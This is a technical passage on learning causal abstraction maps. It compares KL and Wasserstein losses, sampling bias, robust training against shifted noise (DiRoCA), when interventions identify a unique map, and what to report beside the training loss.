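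To see the effect on the map, let V₂ have variance 8, so that t = 2 is exact. Suppose a long list of interventions sets X₁ to 1 half the time and to −1 otherwise, and the learner estimates the moments separately for each intervention. Averaging over many interventions cancels the random errors but not the bias. The best positive t is then:

| Samples per intervention, at each level | W2 | KL(mapped‖high) | KL(high‖mapped) |
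|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.63 | 1.42 | 2.82 |
| 10 | 1.81 | 1.74 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 2.02 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two directions of KL err in opposite ways because each divides by a different sample variance. A sample variance is sometimes very small by chance, so its inverse is too large on average. KL(mapped‖high) divides by the high-level variance, which gives too much weight to the terms that favour a small map. KL(high‖mapped) divides by the mapped variance, which grows with t, so its error favours a large map.

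With n samples of h high-level variables, the inverse of a Gaussian sample covariance is too large on average by the factor (n − 1)/(n − h − 2). The average is infinite when n is h + 1 or h + 2, and the inverse does not exist when n is h or less. In an example with ten high-level variables, an exact map and a known high-level distribution, only the mapped moments are estimated, and both KL divergences should be zero. With 20 samples, KL(high‖mapped) averages 5.65 and KL(mapped‖high) averages 2.07. With 100 samples, they average 0.39 and 0.34. W2 contains no inverse, so it stays finite however few samples there are.

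The number of low-level variables does not affect these figures, because the formulas invert only h×h matrices. But having more low-level variables makes overfitting easier, since a row of T with 50 free entries can match the sample means of 50 interventions exactly, including their sampling errors. Held-out data can reveal this. Kekić and colleagues train on 70 per cent of their simulations, and when they repeat training from several starting points, they keep the run with the lowest loss on a separate validation set.

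### Pooling, shrinkage and ridge terms

The best repair is often to use more of the data for each estimate. Hard interventions that fix the same variables at different values share one covariance matrix, so a learner can pool their samples after subtracting each intervention's mean. With ten samples for each of many interventions, pooling changes the three values of t in the table from 1.81, 1.74 and 2.30 to 1.88, 1.92 and 2.08. Only the bias of the squared mean error remains, which the learner can estimate from the formula above and subtract.

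The Gaussian method of Felekis and colleagues pools the data further. It inverts the causal equations to recover the noise, estimates the noise's mean and covariance once at each level, and computes the moments under every intervention from those estimates. This uses the data well if the equations are right, but an error in one coefficient affects the computed moments under many interventions.

When pooling is not enough, shrinkage stabilises the inverse by replacing the sample covariance with a weighted average of itself and a simpler matrix, such as the identity times the average variance. Suppose ten variables are independent with variance 1. The eigenvalues of their true covariance are all 1, but with 20 samples the eigenvalues of the sample covariance typically run from about 0.1 to 2.5. Averaging the sample covariance equally with the identity narrows the range to about 0.55 to 1.75,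 so the largest eigenvalue of the inverse falls from about 9 to 1.8.

Shrinkage also introduces bias. Under do(X₁ = 1), X₂ and X₃ have variances 1 and 2. Giving the simpler matrix a weight of 20 per cent lowers the variance of X₃ to 1.9 and raises the best t under W2 from 2 to 2.03, even with perfect data. The weight should therefore fall as the sample grows. Variables that an intervention fixes should stay out of the calculation, because shrinkage would give them variance they do not have.

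Adding a ridge term (a small multiple of the identity) to a covariance also bounds its inverse. Adding it to both Ŝ and Σ is the same as adding independent noise to both distributions, and has the same effects on KL as under hard interventions. Adding it only to the low-level covariance is worse, because the mapped variance grows with t² while the high-level variance does not change.

### What the formulas measure without Gaussianity

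The Gaussian W2 formula gives a lower bound on W2 for any distributions with finite covariances, and in this general use it is called the Gelbrich distance. This holds because the derivation uses only means and covariances, and already assumes the covariances between paired outcomes that make the distance smallest. For Gaussians, some coupling reaches the bound, so the formula is exact.

*DiSKO* (2026), a paper on controlling the distribution of a nonlinear system's states, gives the same fact in terms of sets. All distributions within a W2 distance r of a given distribution have means and covariances within a Gelbrich distance r of that distribution's mean and covariance. The reverse does not hold. For example, a variable that is −√2 or √2 with equal probability has mean 0 and variance 2, like N(0, 2), so the Gelbrich distance between them is zero, but their squared W2 distance is 0.81.

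With the true moments, a positive Gelbrich error thus proves that a map is not exact, whatever the shape of the noise, but a zero error shows only that the means and covariances match. The bound also holds for the average and the maximum over interventions.

For KL, the result depends on which distribution is Gaussian. Suppose the high-level distribution is Gaussian and the mapped distribution P is not, and let G be the Gaussian with the mean and covariance of P. Then

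KL(P‖high) = KL(G‖high) + KL(P‖G).

This holds because the logarithm of the ratio between two Gaussian densities is quadratic, so its average is the same under P as under G. The first term on the right is the usual Gaussian formula. The second term measures how far the mapped distribution is from Gaussian. This second term depends on T, but training with the Gaussian formula leaves it out.

Ignoring it does no harm in the running example, where T has one free entry, because rescaling a variable does not change how far it is from Gaussian. But it can matter when the map chooses between variables. Suppose U₂ is uniform, still with variance 1, and the map may compute Y₂ from tar alone or from cancer alone. Under do(X₁ = 1), the losses are:

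| Source of Y₂ | Gaussian formula | Departure from Gaussian | True KL(mapped‖high) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar, multiplied by 1.618 | 0.056 | 0.176 | 0.233 |
| Cancer, multiplied by 1.215 | 0.197 | 0.002 | 0.199 |

The Gaussian formula gives a lower value for tar than for cancer, although the true divergence is lower for cancer. Tar inherits the uniform shape of U₂, but in cancer the Gaussian noise U₃ smooths out most of that shape.

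KL(high‖mapped) has a matching decomposition when the mapped distribution is Gaussian and the high-level one is not. The extra term measures how far the high-level distribution is from Gaussian. It does not depend on T, so it does not affect which map is best.

If the distribution in the second position is not Gaussian, the formula can give a value above or below the true KL divergence. Suppose the mapped distribution is N(0, 1), and the high-level distribution is N(0, 1) with probability 0.99 and N(0, 10,000) otherwise. The true KL(mapped‖high) is at most 0.01, but the rare large values raise the high-level variance to 101, so the formula gives 1.81.

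### The Gaussian loss on simulators

TCR relies on this approximation because, as Kekić and colleagues explain, KL is hard to estimate without assumptions about the densities. For each intervention, the method computes the sample mean and covariance of the simulator's output, maps them, and puts them into the Gaussian formula. In the paper's two main simulator experiments, each training batch has 64 interventions with 128 runs each. Sampling error adds only about 0.02 to the loss when there is one cause and one target and both the map and the high-level model are fixed.

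In one experiment, a ball starts on the left of a landscape with two valleys and loses energy to friction until it settles in one of them. The interventions shift the ball's velocity by small random amounts at each time step. The target is positive if the ball ends on the right and negative if it ends on the left, so the target's distribution has two peaks when both outcomes are likely. A Gaussian with the same mean and variance can have its highest density between the valleys, where almost no run ends.

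TCR still found a sensible cause, with its weight on the ball's position and velocity around the time the ball either crosses the central hump or fails to. The position near the end of the run would predict the outcome better, but by then a push has little effect on it. The learned cause also separated runs with enough momentum to cross from runs without it. These are qualitative checks, and the paper does not compare the map with one trained on a non-Gaussian divergence.

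The experiment with four masses joined by springs is an easier case for the approximation. The target is the speed of the centre of mass in a diagonal direction. Forces between the masses cancel in the total momentum, so the target is a linear function of the initial velocities and the shifts, which are both drawn from Gaussians. The target is therefore Gaussian too, even though the individual masses move nonlinearly. TCR recovered the horizontal and vertical motion of the centre of mass as two separate causes, with weights on the interventions proportional to the masses.

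Kekić and colleagues name the Gaussian approximation and the linear maps as limitations for complex simulations. Nonlinear maps can produce distributions that are far from Gaussian. *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies* therefore adds a penalty that pushes the distribution of the learned cause towards a Gaussian. The penalty compares cumulative distribution functions, which give the probability of falling below each value, at a finite set of points. It makes the Gaussian approximation more accurate for the cause but rules out some causes whose true distribution has two peaks.

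### Training against shifted noise

Even with perfect estimates, the noise may change between training and use. For example, a new population may vary more in how much tar the lungs retain. Felekis and colleagues designed DiRoCA for this problem. With the fixed-noise W2 objective e(T) now depending on the low-level noise distribution ρˡ and the high-level one ρʰ, it solves

min over T of max over ρˡ, ρʰ of e(T; ρˡ, ρʰ).

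The maximum runs over two Wasserstein balls. The low-level ball contains the noise distributions within W2 distance εˡ of the estimated distribution, and the high-level ball has radius εʰ. If both radii are zero, the problem reduces to the ordinary one.

In the Gaussian version, the noise covariances are diagonal, so the ball contains every choice of noise means and standard deviations for which

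(change in means)² + (change in standard deviations)² ≤ ε²,

where each square is a sum over the variables.

Under do(X₁ = 1) in the original running example, setting both radii to 0.5 lowers the best t from 1.333 to about 1.18. A larger t amplifies changes in the low-level noise more, so protecting against them favours a smaller t. The high-level radius has no effect here because it adds the same 0.5 to the worst-case W2 for every t. If V₂ has variance 8, the exact map t = 2 remains the best until the low-level radius reaches about 0.71.

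The two noise distributions can change independently in this setup, so robustness differs from finding a relation that always holds. If V₂ equals 2U₂ + 2U₃, then t = 2 stays exact under every shift of the low-level noise, because the high-level noise shifts with it. DiRoCA also allows V₂ to change alone. This changes the high-level distribution but not the mapped one, so no map can be exact for both the old and the new V₂, and the method can only find a compromise.

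### The two steps of the training

DiRoCA alternates between improving the map and worsening the noise. Each round has five steps of the first kind and two of the second:

1. The map's step holds the noise fixed and moves T down the gradient of the W2 loss.
2. The adversary's step holds T fixed and moves the noise means and covariances in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside a ball, the method scales its distance from the estimated means and standard deviations back to the radius.

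Training stops when the loss changes by less than 10⁻⁴ between rounds.

For the covariances, the adversary's step replaces the trace of the matrix root with the upper bound √(tr Ŝ · tr Σ). The trace equals the nuclear norm of Ŝ^½Σ^½ (the sum of its singular values), and the bound is the product of the Frobenius norms of Ŝ^½ and Σ^½ (each the root of the sum of squared entries). With the factor 2 of the W2 formula kept, the covariance term becomes (√tr Ŝ − √tr Σ)², the squared difference between the square roots of the total variances. This surrogate never exceeds the true covariance error, and the two are equal for one variable. With several variables, changes that preserve the total variance don't affect the surrogate. For example, if both covariances start as the identity for two variables and the adversary changes the mapped variances to 1.9 and 0.1, the true error rises from 0 to 0.61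 while the surrogate stays at 0. Because such a change doesn't increase the surrogate, the adversary's step doesn't favor it, and the map isn't trained against it.

The paper prints the surrogate without the factor 2, as tr Ŝ + tr Σ − √(tr Ŝ · tr Σ). In this form it is not a lower bound, although the text describes it as one. For one variable with mapped standard deviation a and high-level standard deviation b, the printed expression is

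a² + b² − ab = (a − b)² + ab.

When a = b the true error is zero, but the expression equals a². An adversary could therefore raise the expression by inflating both noises equally, without increasing the true error. When a is between b/2 and b, raising a increases the expression even though it reduces the true error. The missing factor may be only a misprint, since the formula for the full loss includes it. Read literally, the printed algorithm also counts the product term twice, because it takes the gradient of the whole surrogate and then applies a separate shrinking step for that term.

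The sample-based version avoids the matrix root. It moves each recovered noise value by its own amount and limits the sum of the squared movements. Felekis and colleagues prove an upper bound on the resulting worst-case loss, the average over interventions of

(rʰ + ‖Z‖ + rˡ‖T‖)².

Here rˡ and rʰ are the radii multiplied by the square root of the number of samples, ‖Z‖ is the Frobenius norm of the unperturbed errors, and ‖T‖ is the largest factor by which T stretches a vector. The last term again shows why robustness favours small maps. According to one lemma, this expression is the exact maximum for a single intervention, but the proof gives only an upper bound. If T has no output in the direction of the errors, for instance, low-level perturbations cannot add to them directly. The theorem still holds because it needs only the upper bound.

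The bound applies to perturbations added directly to the observed variables. In the chain, a change in U₂ also affects X₃, so a guarantee for shifted noise would have to include the matrix that maps the noise to the observed variables.

### Choosing the radius

Felekis and colleagues offer a theory for the radius. In the Gaussian case, with N samples and a failure probability η at one level, the true noise distribution lies within

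ε = log(c/η)/√N

of the estimated one with probability at least 1 − η, where c is a constant that depends on the distribution. The squared W2 between pairs of independent distributions is the sum of the squared distances at the two levels, so the combined radius is √(εˡ² + εʰ²). Without the Gaussian assumption, the radius shrinks only as N^(−1/d) for d variables when d is above 2. With six variables, halving it takes 64 times as much data.

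The theory doesn't give a value for c, so the paper sets the constants by hand in its experiments. With c = 1, η = 0.05 and 8,000 training samples (80% of the 10,000 generated), the Gaussian formula gives about 0.03. The paper reports 0.11 for both levels, in both SLC, the smoking problem, and LiLUCAS, the larger lung cancer problem.

A more basic limitation is that this radius covers only sampling error within a single environment. It goes to zero as the sample grows, but the difference between two populations does not. Someone who expects the noise to change has to base the radius on what they know about the likely changes.

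### Results under contaminated test data

The Gaussian experiments use five-fold cross-validation. The error is the Wasserstein distance between a Gaussian fitted to the mapped test samples and one fitted to the high-level test samples, averaged over interventions. For the shifted tests, Felekis and colleagues add independent Gaussian noise to every variable at both levels, with standard deviation 5 for SLC and 10 for LiLUCAS.

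| Method | SLC, clean | SLC, shifted | LiLUCAS, clean | LiLUCAS, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust (radius 0) | 1.25 | 6.74 | 5.45 | 64.73 |
| Barycentre baseline | 2.63 | 8.43 | 5.75 | 55.11 |
| DiRoCA, theoretical radius (0.11) | 2.67 | 11.28 | 5.86 | 61.86 |
| DiRoCA, radius 1 | 2.01 | 4.14 | 6.97 | 48.05 |
| DiRoCA, radius 2 | 1.74 | 2.37 | 5.53 | 25.79 |
| DiRoCA, radius 4 | 1.90 | 2.59 | 6.81 | 22.99 |
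| DiRoCA, radius 8 | 1.90 | 2.59 | 6.81 | 23.00 |

A radius of 2 gives a good trade-off between clean and shifted error on both problems. Compared with the non-robust method, it raises the clean error by 39 per cent on SLC and 1 per cent on LiLUCAS, and lowers the shifted error by 65 and 60 per cent. But the paper picks the radius that performed best in each setting, which a user could not do without data from the shifted environment.

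The theoretical radius does worse than the non-robust method in three of the four columns, and on SLC it has the highest error of all under shift. It covers only sampling error, so it is not expected to protect against a large shift. It is more puzzling that the error on clean SLC data more than doubles, because the radius of 0.11 is close to zero, where DiRoCA and the non-robust method have the same objective. The two runs may have reached different local minima, or the alternating updates may not have converged.

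The nearly identical results for radii 4 and 8 also suggest that the training does not fully solve the stated problem. A larger ball allows worse noise, so a true adversary would always use the larger radius. The adversary appears to stop before it reaches a radius of 4, in which case the nominal radius overstates the protection.

The shifted test can also give a poor abstraction a lower error than a good one. Adding noise of variance τ² to every variable turns the mapped covariance into TSTᵀ + τ²TTᵀ and the high-level covariance into Σ + τ²I. When τ is large, the error depends mainly on how close TTᵀ is to the identity. In the running example, with V₂ at variance 8 and added noise of standard deviation 5, the exact map t = 2 has a squared W2 of 21.6 under do(X₁ = 1), while t = 1, which halves the effect of smoking, has only 1.3.

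Felekis and colleagues justify adding noise to the observed variables by noting that shifts in the causal noise also reach those variables additively. But a shift in U₂ would affect both tar and cancer, while the test adds separate noise to each. The test also adds noise to variables that an intervention has fixed. The added noise resembles measurement error more than a new population. DiRoCA's preference for small maps helps in such a test, so part of its advantage may come from the form of the noise.

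The sample-based version gains less. With a radius of 4, the error under shift falls from 393 to 358 on SLC and from 1,291 to 982 on LiLUCAS. In a nonlinear version of the lung cancer problem, the ranking of the methods depends on the test samples even without contamination. When the test reuses the noise values from training, the non-robust method has an error of 2.42 and DiRoCA with radius 4 has an error of 13.48. With fresh noise, the errors are 16.39 and 8.98. Felekis and colleagues conclude that the non-robust method overfits. However, the score is a squared difference between paired rows. If fresh rows at the two levels are independent, the score penalises large maps regardless of how well the distributions match.

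In the abstract of their ICML 2026 paper, Felekis and colleagues also report robustness to errors in the causal equations and in the intervention map, but the Gaussian results are mixed. When the test data for SLC come from equations with a sine function, the theoretical radius has the lowest error (0.40, against 2.96 for the non-robust method), even though it was the worst choice under added noise. When the intervention map for SLC contains wrong pairings, the non-robust method has the lowest error (0.71, against 1.43 for the best DiRoCA radius). On LiLUCAS with wrong pairings, a radius of 2 gives slightly lower error than the non-robust method (5.55 against 5.63).

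## Whether a small divergence means the right map

A training loss near zero shows that the mapped and high-level distributions nearly agree under the training interventions. But users usually want to know whether the learned map is close to the true map between the two levels, and whether it stays accurate under interventions left out of training. A map with zero training loss can still be far from the true one and inaccurate under those interventions.

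### Several maps with zero loss

Let V₂ have variance 8 in the running example, so that t = 2 is exact, and suppose we have only observational data. All the means are zero, so a map has zero loss exactly when TSTᵀ = Σ. Every divergence is zero at every such map, so we can't distinguish these maps by choosing a different divergence.

If T satisfies the equation, so does −T, but other solutions are less obvious. Suppose we know that Y₁ comes from smoking and Y₂ from tar and cancer, so the map is Y₁ = cX₁ and Y₂ = aX₂ + bX₃. The covariances match if

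c² = 1,  c(a + b) = 2,  2a² + 4ab + 3b² = 12.

These equations have four solutions. For each, the table gives the squared W2 without an intervention, under do(X₁ = 1) paired with do(Y₁ = 1), and under do(X₃ = 1) paired with do(Y₂ = 2).

| Map | No intervention | do(X₁ = 1) | do(X₃ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y₁ = X₁, Y₂ = 2X₃ (true) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y₁ = X₁, Y₂ = 4X₂ − 2X₃ | 0 | 0 | 48 |
| Y₁ = −X₁, Y₂ = −2X₃ | 0 | 20 | 16 |
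| Y₁ = −X₁, Y₂ = −4X₂ + 2X₃ | 0 | 20 | 32 |

Setting smoking to 1 rules out the last two maps, which give Y₂ a mean of −2 instead of 2.

The second map passes this test, and it would pass for any other value of smoking. Under do(X₁ = x), 4X₂ − 2X₃ has mean 2x and variance 8, as it should. But if two people have the same amount of tar, this map gives the lower value of "cancer" to the one with more cancer, and only an intervention on cancer itself reveals this mistake.

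If both rows of T can use all three low-level variables, T has six unknown entries but there are still only three equations, so the zero-loss maps form a continuous family. *Operationalising Relative Causal Knowledge* (2026) treats this as normal when abstractions have to be learned from distributions, because without additional structure the data determine only a class of equivalent maps.

### Recovery experiments

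D'Acunto and colleagues work without interventional data, so this ambiguity affects their method directly. They acknowledge that a map with zero loss may not be the true map, and that only the true map guarantees interventional consistency. Their experiments measure how often a zero-loss map is the true one.

The main experiment generated 30 true maps for each of three problem sizes, from 12 low-level variables to 2, 4 or 6 high-level ones. The learning methods were given the assignment of low-level variables to high-level ones and had to find only the weights.

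All the methods reached a low KL at every size. The learned weights approached the true ones with more high-level variables, but were far from them with only 2. Sign errors cannot explain the gap, because the distance measure compares absolute values. The distance between the sum of two variables and their difference, for example, would be zero. The learned maps had the correct structure, but the methods took that structure as an input.

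D'Acunto and colleagues suggest that the set of zero-loss maps grows when the high-level model is much smaller than the low-level one. Counting equations supports this. The map has 12 unknown weights. Matching the covariance gives h(h + 1)/2 equations, and requiring each row to have length one adds h more. For h = 2 there are 5 equations, so the weights can change in at least 7 directions without affecting the loss. For h = 4 there are 14 equations and for h = 6 there are 27, so only isolated solutions normally remain unless the blocks are very unequal in size.

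Interventions could remove the seven free directions, but more starting points or a better solver would not. With two blocks of six variables, each shift that moves the means in both blocks adds two equations, so four different shifts would normally be enough.

A second experiment, with 4 low-level and 2 high-level variables, withheld part of the structure, namely which high-level variable 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the low-level variables belonged to. CLinSEPAL, which builds the structure into the map, was the only method that consistently returned constructive maps. With 75 per cent withheld, it still reached a low KL divergence, but its weights were slightly further from the true ones.

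The third experiment used brain scans of a resting adult, with activity in 45 regions as the low-level variables. D'Acunto and colleagues chose a true map themselves and used it to generate the high-level data, so an exact map was certain to exist. The experiment therefore tests whether CLinSEPAL can recover a map, not whether coarse brain regions form a valid causal model. CLinSEPAL recovered the true map when there were 14 larger regions and the structure was known, a case with 119 equations for 45 weights.

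With 8 functional networks, such as the motor and visual networks, the structure was partly unknown. When the uncertainty was low, CLinSEPAL found the right structure, but some weights differed from the true ones. When the uncertainty was higher, it also assigned some regions to the wrong network. Even if the structure were known, there would be only 44 equations for 45 weights, so at least one degree of freedom would remain.

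### When interventions determine the map

Kekić and colleagues prove that shift interventions can make the zero-loss map unique up to scale. Their result for TCR assumes that the low-level model, which may contain cycles, is linear with Gaussian noise. The target must be a known weighted sum of one group of variables, and that group must not influence the remaining variables, which are the candidate causes.

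The interventions have to act on every candidate, in one of two ways:

- The shifts follow a continuous distribution that covers all small shifts around zero.
- The list includes the case without an intervention and at least as many linearly independent shifts as there are candidates.

Under either condition, exactly one map to a single cause has zero loss, up to a constant factor. If the target is a single variable, each candidate's weight in the cause is its direct effect on the target, and its weight in the intervention map is its total effect. The general formula in the main text would make all the weights in the cause zero in this case. This seems to be a misprint, since a later version in the appendix gives the direct effects.

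In the chain, with cancer as the target, the cause has all its weight on tar, because smoking affects cancer only through tar. In the intervention map, smoking and tar have equal weights, because shifting either by 1 raises cancer by 1.

The proof uses the fact that, when the loss is zero, the change in the target's mean is proportional to the change in the cause's mean under every shift. Each linearly independent shift gives one equation for the weights, so having as many of these shifts as candidates determines all the weights. The proof requires only that KL is zero exactly when the two distributions are equal and that it varies continuously with the intervention. W2 has both properties, so the result holds for it too.

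Zero loss may not identify a single map unless the experiments intervene on every candidate. Kekić and colleagues prove that if the experiments shift smoking but never tar, at least two different maps have zero loss. In the chain, one map uses tar as the cause and another uses smoking. If a user of the smoking map later shifts tar by 2, cancer rises by 2 although the supposed cause has not changed, and KL(mapped‖high) goes from 0 to 1. Kekić and colleagues note that tar predicts cancer better, but that smoking is easier to interpret as a cause because the experiments acted on it.

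Even the unique map is guaranteed only for shifts. Fixing smoking at a value instead reduces the variance of tar from 2 to 1. A high-level shift leaves the variance of the cause at 2, so the best match has a KL(mapped‖high) of 0.097. The mechanism from tar to cancer is still correct, so the whole error is in the distribution of tar.

For several causes, the map is unique up to their scale and order if it has the largest number of causes that zero loss permits and the effects along different paths to the target do not cancel. The causes also have to use separate blocks of variables, which TCR encourages with penalties. Without these penalties, the experiment with four masses on springs gave two causes that mixed the horizontal and vertical motion, so a small KL alone did not separate them.

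Kekić and colleagues also checked the single-cause result by training on 20 random linear Gaussian models, and the learned weights converged to those in the formula.

*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* proves a similar result for high-level variables that lie between low-level causes and low-level effects. The theorem assumes that each high-level variable has at least one effect with no other parent, and that the effects are linear in the high-level variables. Under these assumptions, two models with the same graph that agree on the low-level variables can differ only in the scale and zero point of each high-level variable. As in TCR, the guarantee depends on assumptions about the causal structure, and a small loss would not be enough without them.

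### A benchmark with deliberately broken explanations

Méloux and colleagues ask more broadly which measures of error can distinguish a valid high-level explanation from an invalid one. They assembled ten systems with agreed explanations, including gas particles and the ideal gas law, simulated animals and the standard predator–prey equations, and a processor described by its transistors or its instructions. They then broke each explanation, for example by reversing a causal rule, and scored the valid and broken versions with over thirty metrics.

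The metrics included KL, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and maximum mean discrepancy, but the benchmark used these only to compare the systems' outputs for different inputs. Its causal metrics also use interventions on variables inside the system. In one of six additional tests, the low-level model computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3, while the broken high-level model computes m = 3x and then z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3, so comparing z for different values of x cannot reveal the error. Fixing m at 6 does reveal it, because the first model then gives z = 9 and the second gives z = 7.

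In two of the six tests, the error is in variables that the map leaves out. In one of them, two unmapped switches can turn on the output through a backup path when their values differ. To detect such errors, the proposed metric, the Causal Abstraction Error (CAE), also sets unmapped variables to random values. If this changes the mapped output, CAE rises. CAE was the only metric to detect all six errors, and versions that left the unmapped variables alone missed only these two.

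The evidence for intervening on unmapped variables is narrower than this suggests, because most of the ten systems have no unmapped variables. Méloux and colleagues name the logic circuit and the gene network as exceptions, but elsewhere they say the logic circuit has none either. The evidence therefore comes mainly from the two tests designed to need such interventions.

Whether a map should pass this check also depends on what the high-level model is for. In the running example with t = 2 and V₂ at variance 8, tar is unmapped. Shifting tar by 1 raises the mapped cancer variable by 2 but doesn't change the high-level model, so the squared W2 is 4. But leaving out tar is legitimate as long as nobody intervenes on it, as Rubenstein and colleagues proved. In the circuits, Méloux and colleagues classify such intermediate variables as "internal" and exempt them from the check. The modeller therefore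 has to decide which omitted variables should have no effect and which only carry an effect from one variable to another.

CAE scores settled after about 30 random interventions on most systems, though the gas simulation needed more. Rare errors take more interventions to find. Méloux and colleagues tested this with small neural networks that rank the items in a list, using an explanation that fails only when the first item is the smallest. For a list of length n, this happens with probability 1/n, and detecting the error with 95 per cent probability took about 2.5n interventions. If an explanation fails on 1 per cent of interventions, 30 random ones have a 74 per cent chance of missing the failure, and it takes 299 to reduce that chance below 5 per cent.

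The benchmark does not show which divergence to use inside a causal metric, because it never varies the divergence while holding the interventions fixed. It also does not compare the average with the maximum. Méloux and colleagues prefer the average because it is easier to estimate by sampling. With so few interventions, the largest observed error is also a poor estimate of the true maximum, since the worst intervention may not be in the sample.

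The gas simulation also shows that an explanation can be valid only within a certain range. At a density of 0.05 in the simulation's units, the ideal gas law predicted pressure with an error of 0.02. The error rose steadily with density and was close to 1 above 0.45, where the particles interact too strongly for the law to hold. A test set with only dilute gases would not have revealed this failure.

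### What to report beside the loss

The most informative addition is the error on held-out interventions, but how informative it is depends on which interventions we hold out. TCR's held-out simulations use new draws from the same distribution of interventions, so they cannot reveal errors that appear only when someone intervenes on a different variable. For example, the second map in the table of four zero-loss maps would score perfectly on a test with new values of smoking.

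It is better to leave out all the interventions on one variable, train on the others, and test on that variable. In a linear Gaussian model with zero-mean noise, one nonzero intervention value per variable is enough, because the covariance is the same for every value and the error in the mean is proportional to the value. Extra experiments are therefore more useful on new variables than on new values. For nonlinear systems such as the gas, the test also has to cover the range of values that users will need.

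The method cannot always leave out a whole variable. If it learns the intervention map, as TCR does, the training data contain no information about the weight of any variable they never shift. The report should then list the variables that no intervention acted on and make no claim about them.

We should report the held-out error for each kind of intervention, along with the average and maximum, since the average depends on how we weight the interventions. Even an exact map has a positive loss when we estimate the moments from samples, so we also need a reference value for these errors. The divergence between two halves of the high-level sample roughly shows how much error to expect from sampling alone.

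A second divergence helps when no exact map exists. In the original running example, where V₂ has variance 2, we can score each minimiser at x = 1 with the other loss:

| Map | KL(mapped‖high) | Squared W2 |
|---|---|---|
| t = 1.215, from KL(mapped‖high) | 0.197 | 0.708 |
| t = 1.333, from W2 | 0.212 | 0.667 |

Each map scores within 8 per cent of the best possible value on the other loss, so the choice between the two losses matters little here. Both maps are still wrong, because their effects are far from the correct value of 2. A second loss can also reveal errors that look small in the first, such as a mean error in a very predictable variable, which KL penalises far more than W2. If the first loss is exactly zero, computing the second gives no further information.

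Training from several starting points can reveal two problems, provided the report includes more than the best run. If the runs end at different losses, some have stopped at poor local minima. Kekić and colleagues used ten starts for their model with two causes to guard against this. If the runs end at the same low loss but with different maps, the data do not determine the map. D'Acunto and colleagues kept only the best of their 50 runs. The spread among the others could have warned of the problem with 2 high-level variables, even without the true map.

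We can also look for free directions at a single solution. At a zero-loss map, a small change dT leaves the loss at zero, to leading order, if it satisfies

dT mᵢ = 0 and dT SᵢTᵀ + TSᵢdTᵀ = 0

for every intervention i, along with any restrictions on T. These are linear equations, so standard software can count their independent solutions. This finds continuous families of maps, but it misses isolated alternatives such as 4X₂ − 2X₃, for which we still need several starts.

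Maps with different weights may still make the same predictions, so it helps to compare their mapped distributions under the interventions users plan to carry out. If the distributions agree, the choice of map doesn't matter for those interventions. Otherwise, the intervention under which they differ most is a good next experiment. For 2X₃ and 4X₂ − 2X₃, that experiment has to intervene on cancer itself, because the two maps agree under every intervention on smoking.
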